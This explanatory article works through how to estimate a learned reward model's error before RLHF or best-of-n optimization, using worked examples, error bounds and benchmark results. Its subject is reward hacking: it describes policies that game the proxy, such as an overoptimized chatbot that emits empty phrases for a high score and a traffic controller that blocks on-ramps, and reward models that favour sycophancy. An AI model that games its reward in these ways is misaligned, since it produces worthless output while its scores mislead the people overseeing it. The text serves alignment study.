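# Estimating the error of a learned reward model before optimizing against it

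## What a reward model's error is and why optimization magnifies it

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output, usually text, and returns a single number as a proxy for a human judgment of how good the output is. Developers use reward models because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and because much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked mechanically. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust a language model so that its outputs score highly.

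A reward model approximates the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. Its score for any given output may be too high or too low. Before optimizing against the model, a developer would like to know how bad these errors are. This is harder than measuring the accuracy of an ordinary predictor, because optimization changes which outputs matter.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the reason: people can often compare two answers when writing an ideal one would be much harder. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator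 preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually build a reward model. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs. The loss is large when the rejected answer outscores the chosen one.

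The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every answer for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine which score counts as zero, and the size of an error can be stated in points only after the score and the true reward are put on a common scale. For instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model so that outputs from the starting policy (the AI system before optimization) scored zero on average.

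### Two ways of optimizing

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model itself. The usual measure of how far this shifts the distribution of outputs is the KL divergence, a distance-like quantity between the new distribution and the old one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

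Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Developers reward high scores and subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

average score − τ × KL divergence from the starting policy

with τ setting the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. The best possible solution has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer's score sits in the exponent, and so does any error in that score. With τ = 0.5, overrating an answer by two points multiplies its weight by e⁴, about 55.

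### Ten answers, one mistake

Call the reward model's score minus the true reward the proxy error. It is positive when the model overrates an output.

Suppose a language model has ten possible answers to a prompt and gives each equally often. Nine of them have true rewards of 1 through 9, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The tenth has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a 10. The average error is only one point on a ten-point scale, but a best-of-10 draw that contains each answer once returns the answer with a true reward of 0.

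The KL-penalized solution shows the same thing happening by degrees.

| Policy | Average score | Average true reward | Share of worthless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| KL penalty, τ = 5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 21% |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 63% |
| Highest-scored of the ten | 10 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, a little optimization increases the true reward. The reward model is right about nine answers, and the gain from shifting probability toward the better ones outweighs the loss from producing worthless output more often. Further optimization undoes this gain while the reward model's score keeps rising. Overoptimization is the regime in which the score rises while the true reward falls.

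Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the reward model instead of the true reward. For the highest-scored answer it is 9 points, because selecting by true reward would have returned the answer worth 9. Regret can be zero even when disappointment is large. If the model had overrated all ten answers by the same ten points, the top score would be ten points too high, but selection would still return the best answer. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats estimating the winner's value and identifying the winner as separate problems, and only the choice of winner affects regret.

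### Four readings of "how wrong is it?"

The question has at least four answers, and the example gives a different impression under each.

- Ranking accuracy on test pairs is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. The ten answers form 45 pairs. The model orders 36 of them correctly, or 80%.
- Average error on the starting policy's outputs is 1 point.
- Average error on the optimized policy's outputs is 2.1 points at τ = 5, 6.3 at τ = 1, and 10 for the highest-scored answer.
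- Worst-case error, the largest error on any possible output, is 10 points.

An optimized policy's true reward equals its average score minus its average proxy error. The score is known, so the only unknown is the average error on that policy's outputs. Ranking accuracy weights every test pair equally, including pairs of mediocre answers that no optimizer would select. Worst-case error counts only the largest error, even if the optimizer never selects that output. If the worthless answer's score drops from 10 to 5.5, the worst-case error is still 5.5 points, but selection now returns the answer worth 9 and nothing is lost. For a language model, the worst case ranges over every possible string of text, most of which will never appear.

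The reward model's error on the optimized policy's outputs matters most, but nobody can sample it directly in advance, because that policy does not exist yet and its outputs will depend on the reward model's errors. Labelling outputs from the starting policy can easily miss the dangerous ones when they are rare. Suppose one output in a thousand is worthless, but the reward model overrates it by ten points and scores it above everything else. Such outputs add only a hundredth of a point to the average error, and a sample of 500 careful labels has a 61% chance of containing none of them. Best-of-10 would return one about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. A developer can run best-of-n at small n and label the winners, but that already means optimizing against the reward model on a small scale. Reinforcement learning can go further, to outputs that the starting policy would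 practically never produce.

Even a very accurate model can have this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all the options. The true payoff climbs steadily along a scale from 0 to 1, then drops to zero just before the end. A straight line fits this almost perfectly. If the drop occupies the last hundredth of the scale and the best payoff is 1, the mean squared error is about 0.003. The line's highest point is at the very end, where it predicts 0.995 and the true payoff is 0. Refitting on fresh data would not expose the mistake, because it would produce the same line. The example is stylized, as its authors note, but the mechanism needs only a small region where the model overrates the payoff, provided that region contains the model's highest prediction.

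### From shrunken gains to falling quality

When we select the candidate with the highest proxy score, that score overestimates its true reward on average, even if the proxy's error is random noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real on average. Decision analysts call the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it that grows with the number of candidates. With equal variances, the best-scoring of ten candidates is overrated by about 0.8 standard deviations of the score, and the best of a thousand by about 1.6.

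Under these assumptions, more optimization always raises the true reward, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, called the gold reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against the smaller models, however, the gold score first rose and then declined. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce that decline, which requires errors that have heavier tails or that grow as the outputs become more unusual.

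Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ran a similar test of RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The two were correlated on the starting policy's outputs. The starting policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Optimizing without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while optimizing with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The penalized figure is the best result from several penalty strengths, and choosing it required access to the true reward, which a developer does not have in practice. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) prints an answer from an extremely overoptimized model. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the model named no company and repeated phrases about ensuring transparency, compliance and integrity until the answer ended. The answer had a proxy score of 7.1 and a gold score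 of −0.9.

An imperfect proxy is safe if raising its score can never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Any safety must therefore come from limits on the optimization or from knowledge about the particular errors.

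### Where the errors come from

The most obvious source of error is too little data. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. When data is scarce, a reward model's scores also depend partly on luck. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to the same answer. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more evidence could reduce it.

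Labels are also noisy because annotators get tired, misread, or disagree about whether a detailed answer is thorough or long-winded. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, collecting more labels will make the estimate of 70% more precise but won't remove the disagreement. This remaining variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to how it differs from epistemic uncertainty, which is reducible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the boundary between the two is less firm than the names suggest, because what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. For example, if the 30% who disagree all turn out to be physicians, knowing an annotator's profession makes part of the variation predictable.

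Evenly distributed noise in the labels tends to average out, but bias does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how annotators' condition affects their choices, argues that a consistent bias in the labels leads the reward model to give extra reward to whatever features the annotators favored. AI-generated labels can also be biased. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled pairs using a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Test pairs labelled by the same annotators share the bias, so high accuracy on them does not rule it out, and collecting more of the same labels makes the model more confident in the biased preference.

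Such biases persist in good models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard benchmark at the time. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began with a hedge. Adding a hedge before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An older model overrated long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter that bias, gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Removing a known error can evidently leave a new one in the opposite direction.

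The remaining source of error is output unlike anything in the training data. The labels may be plentiful and fair, but the model's score for such output is still an extrapolation. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same problem in a traffic simulation with a hand-written reward instead of a learned one. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A controller optimized for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation observed in ordinary traffic could not reveal the problem.

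The main source of error matters because many methods use measured uncertainty as a proxy for error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's misspecification is bounded by a function of the measured uncertainty. This is plausible for scarce data and for some unfamiliar outputs, but it fails when annotators agree and are all wrong in the same direction.

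### What an advance estimate is for

An inexact estimate of the error is still useful if it is good enough to change a decision. The most basic decision is whether to optimize against the reward model at all. The alternative may be to ship the starting policy unchanged or, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, to replace the learned score with an automatic check of correctness.

The next decision is how hard to optimize, which in practice means choosing n or τ. In the ten-answer example, the same reward model is worth using at τ = 5 and harmful at τ = 1, so judging the model good or bad overall would not help with this choice. An estimate made for one optimization method also does not automatically apply to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence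 to compare the two methods.

Error estimates can also help decide which labels to buy. The classical statistical rule set out by Liu and colleagues favours pairs whose answers differ strongly in their features and whose outcome is hard to predict, since those labels provide the most information about the model's parameters. The rule does not account for which answers the optimizer will favour. In the ten-answer example, a single careful label on the top-scored answer exposes the problem, while a label on a randomly chosen answer has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If the suspected fault is a shared bias, a different kind of label is needed. To detect the length bias, Fein and colleagues took mathematics problems whose answers they could verify, wrote the same correct solution in a short and a long version, and checked whether each still outscored a wrong solution.

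## What mathematics can guarantee from a measured error

A developer can have people carefully label a random sample of the starting policy's outputs, compare the labels with the reward model's scores, and estimate how large the proxy error usually is. This estimate applies only to the policy before optimization, so to draw conclusions about the optimized policy, the developer has to combine it with a measure of how much optimization changes the distribution of outputs. Four standard inequalities combine the two. They require different assumptions about the error, some much easier to check than others.

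### Reweighting the starting policy

Fix a prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, π(y) for the same probability under the optimized policy, and δ(y) for the proxy error. E₀ and E_π are averages over the two policies. The ratio w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) tells us how many times more often the optimized policy gives that answer. Any average over the new policy is then a weighted average over the old one:

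E_π[δ] = E₀[w·δ]

This works as long as the starting policy can produce everything the optimized policy can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that language models meet this condition because they give every string a nonzero probability. But nobody knows beforehand whether the answers with large weights also have large errors.

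The average error also bounds regret. Suppose π has the highest average score among the policies considered, and π* has the highest average true reward. Since π scores at least as well as π*, subtracting the errors from both scores shows that the regret is at most E_π[δ] − E_π*[δ]. Regret can therefore come from overrating the answers π gives or underrating the answers π* gives.

### The four bounds

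The simplest assumption is that the error is uniformly bounded, with |δ(y)| ≤ ε for every possible answer y. Then the average error is at most ε under any policy, and regret is at most 2ε. No sample of labels can establish this assumption, because it covers answers that nobody will ever sample. Laidlaw and colleagues reject it as a description of real reward hacking because, in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Clipping both rewards to a ten-point scale makes the assumption true with ε = 10, but the resulting regret bound of 20 is useless because regret on that scale can't exceed 10.

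The density-ratio bound replaces the worst error with the average one. If no answer becomes more than W times as likely, then

E_π[|δ|] ≤ W · E₀[|δ|]

For best-of-n, W is at most n because the procedure can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n tries is at most n·π₀(y). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution, which gives the same limit. Developers can estimate the error bound before optimizing, since they choose n and can estimate the average absolute error from a labelled sample. With reinforcement learning, the limit on W can be much larger. If scores span ten points and τ = 0.5, the KL-penalized solution can multiply the relative probability of an answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

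The chi-squared bound uses the typical size of the weights instead of the largest one. Let δ̄ be the average error on the starting policy and s its standard deviation there. Because w averages to 1 under the starting policy,

E_π[δ] − δ̄ = E₀[(w − 1)(δ − δ̄)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Hence

E_π[δ] − δ̄ ≤ s · √χ², where χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²]

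χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that for best-of-n it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The bound assumes only that s is finite. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the bound, which is convenient because comparisons don't determine that constant.

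The KL bound grows more slowly with optimization but needs an assumption about extreme errors. It starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function f of the answer:

E_π[f] ≤ K + log E₀[exp(f)], where K is the KL divergence of π from π₀

This is the KL-penalized objective again. With f as the score and τ = 1, no policy can push E_π[f] − K above log E₀[exp(f)], and the exponentially reweighted policy attains it. Now set f = λ(δ − δ̄) for some positive λ, and assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that log E₀[exp(λ(δ − δ̄))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly, large errors must die away at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing by λ gives

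E_π[δ] − δ̄ ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2

and the best choice, λ = √(2K)/σ, turns the right side into σ√(2K). Mroueh uses this argument to cap the reward that an optimized policy can gain. Here the proxy error takes the place of the reward. Somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, add a term proportional to K.

A developer can fix K in advance. For best-of-n, the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives only an upper limit on K. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers with different scores, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large n gets. Using the formula therefore makes the guarantee more cautious but keeps it valid. In reinforcement learning, the developer can stop training at a chosen K, but this does not limit χ², because rare answers with enormous weights add little to K and a great deal to χ².

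The parameter σ is the weak point because a sample shows the ordinary spread of the errors, but the assumption concerns errors so rare that the sample probably contains none.

### A Gaussian example at n = 64

Suppose true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the starting policy's outputs, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have standard deviation √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 64 normal draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 64 outputs averages about 2.62.

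Error contributes 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or one fifth, so on average one fifth of the winner's score is error. That is about 0.52, and the other 2.10 is true reward.

The bounds give much larger figures. The KL divergence is at most 3.17 nats, so the KL bound is 0.5 × √6.35, or about 1.26. The chi-squared divergence is at most 31.25, so the chi-squared bound is 0.5 × √31.25, or about 2.8. Multiplying the average absolute error, 0.40, by 64 gives a bound of 25.5. No uniform bound exists, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

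| n | Average error actually selected | KL bound | Chi-squared bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.8 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 11.2 | 399 |

Subtracting an error bound from the score gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. At n = 64, the KL bound gives a minimum of 1.36, which is enough to justify using the reward model. The chi-squared bound gives a minimum of only −0.17, which does not rule out that the optimized policy is worse than the starting policy, which averages 0.

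Even the KL bound is more than twice the actual error of 0.52, because it has to cover every policy within 3.17 nats. One such policy selects outputs purely for their error and would reach an average error of 1.26. Best-of-64 selects on the score, which here consists mostly of true reward. A developer who knew that the error was independent and normal could use 0.52 directly, but one who didn't would need the bounds.

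### Regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse

The 0.52 is an example of regressional Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, which is the mildest, the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the score.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the resulting overestimate its name. In its example, an analyst evaluates three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that much. The regret is zero because no other option was better.

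The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction to the paper that it falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. In the Gaussian example, selecting by true reward would have returned an output worth 2.34, so the regret is about 0.25, roughly half the disappointment.

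Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. In the Gaussian example, multiplying every score by 0.8 turns the winner's 2.62 into 2.10, its average true reward. The adjustment needs the ratio of the two variances, which the analyst can estimate from gold labels. It doesn't improve the choice here because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. It can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others, because it shrinks those more.

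### When the loose bounds are nearly exact

The chi-squared and density-ratio bounds look loose in the Gaussian example, but less so for the earlier reward model whose only mistake is to overrate one worthless output in a thousand by ten points and rank it first. The standard deviation of that model's error is 0.32.

Best-of-10 has an average error of 0.0995, and the density-ratio bound is 0.1. Best-of-1,000 has an average error of 6.3, while the density-ratio bound is 10 and the chi-squared bound is 7.1. These bounds allow for all of the error being in the outputs that selection favors, as it is in this example.

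The error in this case is so lopsided that its ordinary standard deviation, 0.32, is not a valid σ for the KL bound. Using it gives a bound of 1.1 for n = 1,000, far below the actual 6.3. The smallest valid σ is about 2.7, which raises the bound to 9.2. A developer whose 500 labels happened to contain no worthless output would see no error, and every method that relies on the sample would give a bound of zero.

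Because of sampling error, finding no bad outputs among 500 still allows a true rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence. If errors can reach ten points, the chi-squared bound at n = 64 is then about 4.4 points instead of zero.

A cleverer algorithm can't escape this problem entirely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a lower limit on regret using a coverage coefficient, which for a good policy π* is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over that policy's own answers. This is the same as 1 + χ². It equals 1 when the starting policy already behaves like π* and grows as good answers become rarer in the starting policy. Let ε now stand for the root-mean-square error on the starting policy and C for the coverage coefficient. For any algorithm that uses the reward model, there is some true reward consistent with the measured error for which the regret is at least

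¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose the ideal answer appears once in 400 draws, so C = 400, and the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measured error then can't guarantee a regret below 0.25 for any algorithm. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't imply that a typical reward model will do this badly.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues show that regret is at most the sum of two terms, up to constants and logarithms. The first, proportional to C/n, reflects the risk of never drawing a good answer. The second, √(n·ε²), reflects the risk of selecting an answer the reward model scored wrongly, and it grows with n. Choosing n to balance the two gives a regret bound proportional to ε^(2/3), so reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces the bound only by a factor of four. They also prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, though a pessimistic algorithm can reach the lower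 limit on regret.

More labels of the same kind may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues show that RLHF can have the same problem as the straight line fitted to unlimited data. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's outputs can still be the wrong model for the optimized policy.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model with each comparison weighted by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce both answers. This needs no new labels, but the guaranteed error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. For best-of-64, a pair of answers can have a weight of up to 64 × 64 = 4,096. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, restoring the original guarantee could take almost 17 million times as many.

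### Heavy-tailed errors

Under the KL bound, a small divergence permits only a small error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Their construction takes all the outputs with an error above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these outputs has an error greater than t, so together they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is approximately

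(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P₀(error > t) )

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels the 1/t in front and keeps the product from approaching zero. The product does shrink toward zero as t rises if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy produces the extreme outputs 1% of the time. Its average error rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average error rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If true reward is light-tailed, its average stays close to the starting level throughout. A developer watching the score and the KL divergence would see a large improvement from a barely changed policy.

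The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training with a KL penalty may well not find them. Their result for selection by score alone is more direct. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum score eventually selects outputs whose average true reward is no better than the starting policy's.

Light tails are safe only with a further assumption, independence. Suppose true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on outputs with true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so extreme selection misses the excellent outputs. (The paper gives the limiting average true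 reward as 0. The densities imply 1, the top of the noisy range, which is still a failure, because with independent noise the average would grow without limit.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 outputs from a chat model. The scores on the chat model's outputs looked approximately normal, and most of the other evidence also pointed to light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the test measured scores, not errors, and 16,000 outputs provide little information about one-in-a-million events. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are not independent, which would reconcile light tails with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. A plot of the scores alone could not show this dependence.

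### What a known correlation buys

A developer may find it easier to estimate how well the scores track the true reward than to put both on a common scale. Let r be the correlation between them on the starting policy's outputs, with r above zero. Dividing each by its standard deviation, we can write the score as r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives the central theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

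true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [score gain / σ_score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the starting policy. If r is right and the bracket is positive, the optimized policy is certainly better than the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training objective by subtracting a penalty of σ_score · √(1 − r²) · √χ² from the score. The penalty is about half as strong at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.5.

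In the Gaussian example, r is 0.89. The guaranteed gain rises to 0.69 at n = 9, falls to zero a little above n = 50, and is −0.17 at n = 64. The true reward is 1.33 at n = 9 and keeps rising. A developer who relied on the guarantee would stop early and lose some real improvement, but would be protected against errors much worse than the Gaussian ones.

Like the other sample estimates, the correlation can miss rare, large errors. If one output in a thousand is overrated by ten points and true reward has standard deviation 1, the real correlation is about 0.95. A sample that misses those outputs gives a correlation of 1, and the formula then sets the penalty to zero.

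In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, slightly above the 16.81 from the best KL penalty. Larger differences appeared in tasks with many steps, where the theorem requires comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many steps it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations reached gave a substantial improvement over the starting policy in that task, whereas penalizing changes in action gave none. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

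### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

All the bounds so far depend on the size of the error, which doesn't show whether the reward model scored an answer too high or too low. If the reward model in the ten-answer example had scored the worthless answer −10 instead of 10, the absolute and squared errors would have been the same, but selection would have returned the best answer.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, April 2026) sorts reward-model errors by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises during policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models.

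- Harmful errors include the familiar case of a bad answer with a top score. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is common in the starting policy and the best answer is rare, because training moves probability to the bad answer and may stay there for a long time.
- Benign errors include wrong scores below the starting policy's average score. Training generally moves probability away from such answers anyway, so the exact score hardly matters unless the answer is really the best one. Errors on very improbable answers are also benign, since training rarely encounters them.
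- Beneficial errors give a low score to a mediocre answer that is more common than the best one. An accurate score would draw training toward the mediocre answer and stall it there.

In a simulation of the last category, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8, and all the others had −1. Training on these true rewards concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. Changing that answer's reward to −1 made training go directly to the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

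The proofs assume a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both.

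They also tested whether the classification improves the evaluation of reward models. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a ranking mistake if all the rejected answers score below the starting policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing some of the ways an error can be harmless evidently isn't enough to predict how a given training run will turn out.

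The same error can also change category as training continues. The proof that rare errors are benign requires their starting probability to shrink exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is provably benign in a short run is no longer covered by the proof in a long enough one. A single number for a reward model's error therefore has to be reported with the starting policy, the optimization method and the amount of optimization for which it holds. Even then, a number that measures only the error's size can't distinguish an error that ruins training from one that speeds it up.

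## Held-out gold labels and reward model benchmarks

The bounds in the previous section all start from a measured error. Developers usually measure this error on a holdout, a set of gold-labelled answers or pairs of answers that they keep out of the reward model's training data. A reward model can memorize quirks of the labels it was trained on, and its accuracy on those labels then overstates its accuracy on other data. The holdout's prompts should resemble those the system will face.

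Suppose the reward model orders 750 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly. Its estimated accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 72% to 78%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not cover changes in the prompts, annotators or policy, and optimization changes the policy. It also assumes that the developer tested a single reward model. Testing 100 reward models on the same 2,000 pairs and keeping the best inflates the winner's measured accuracy. If all 100 had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent mistakes, the winner would score about 77.4%. Real reward models share many of their mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller, and scoring the winner on a fresh set of labels would remove it.

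### What 3,000 clean labels rule out

Accuracy is too coarse a measure for rare, severe failures, so a developer may prefer to count those directly. Suppose 3,000 labelled outputs from the starting policy contain none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^3,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, then, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. (A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of labels.)

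That 0.1% failure rate may be tolerable in ordinary use. But if the reward model always scores these failures above everything else, best-of-1,024 returns a failure whenever at least one appears among the draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%. The density-ratio bound multiplies the failure rate by n, the number of draws. Here that gives an upper limit of just over 100%, which is uninformative.

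| n | Highest failure rate that 3,000 clean labels leave open | Clean labels needed to bring it down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 4,800 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 19,100 |
| 256 | 23% | 76,300 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 305,000 |

The number of labels needed grows in proportion to n, at about 300 per draw. A few thousand may be enough for best-of-16, but best-of-1,024 would need a holdout of about 300,000 labels, which hardly anyone could afford.

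These figures are worst cases. The reward model may give failures low scores, in which case selection removes them. Failures may also cluster on a few prompts. If all of them came from one prompt in a hundred, best-of-1,024 would fail almost every time on those prompts and never on the others, for an overall rate of about 1%. A sample without failures can't show which of these situations applies. The formula also can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning, which has no n.

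### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Gold labels are expensive, so many developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a holdout set that someone else built. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used one. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model's score is its ranking accuracy.

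The answers in a reward model benchmark come from assorted language models and people, not from the developer's own starting policy, so the score doesn't estimate the reward model's error on that policy's outputs. The score is useful only if reward models with higher scores tend to produce better policies. Testing this means optimizing a policy against each of many reward models, which is expensive and which few groups have done.

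Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did so in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from the same base model and the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model with identical settings, and computed the normalised drop ratio:

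(gold score of the proxy's policy − gold score of the starting policy) / (gold score of the gold model's policy − gold score of the starting policy)

A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the proxy, a ratio of 0 means that the proxy's policy is no better than the starting policy, and a negative ratio means that it is worse.

Accuracy on RewardBench's answers did predict this ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO being less stable and less local than best-of-n.

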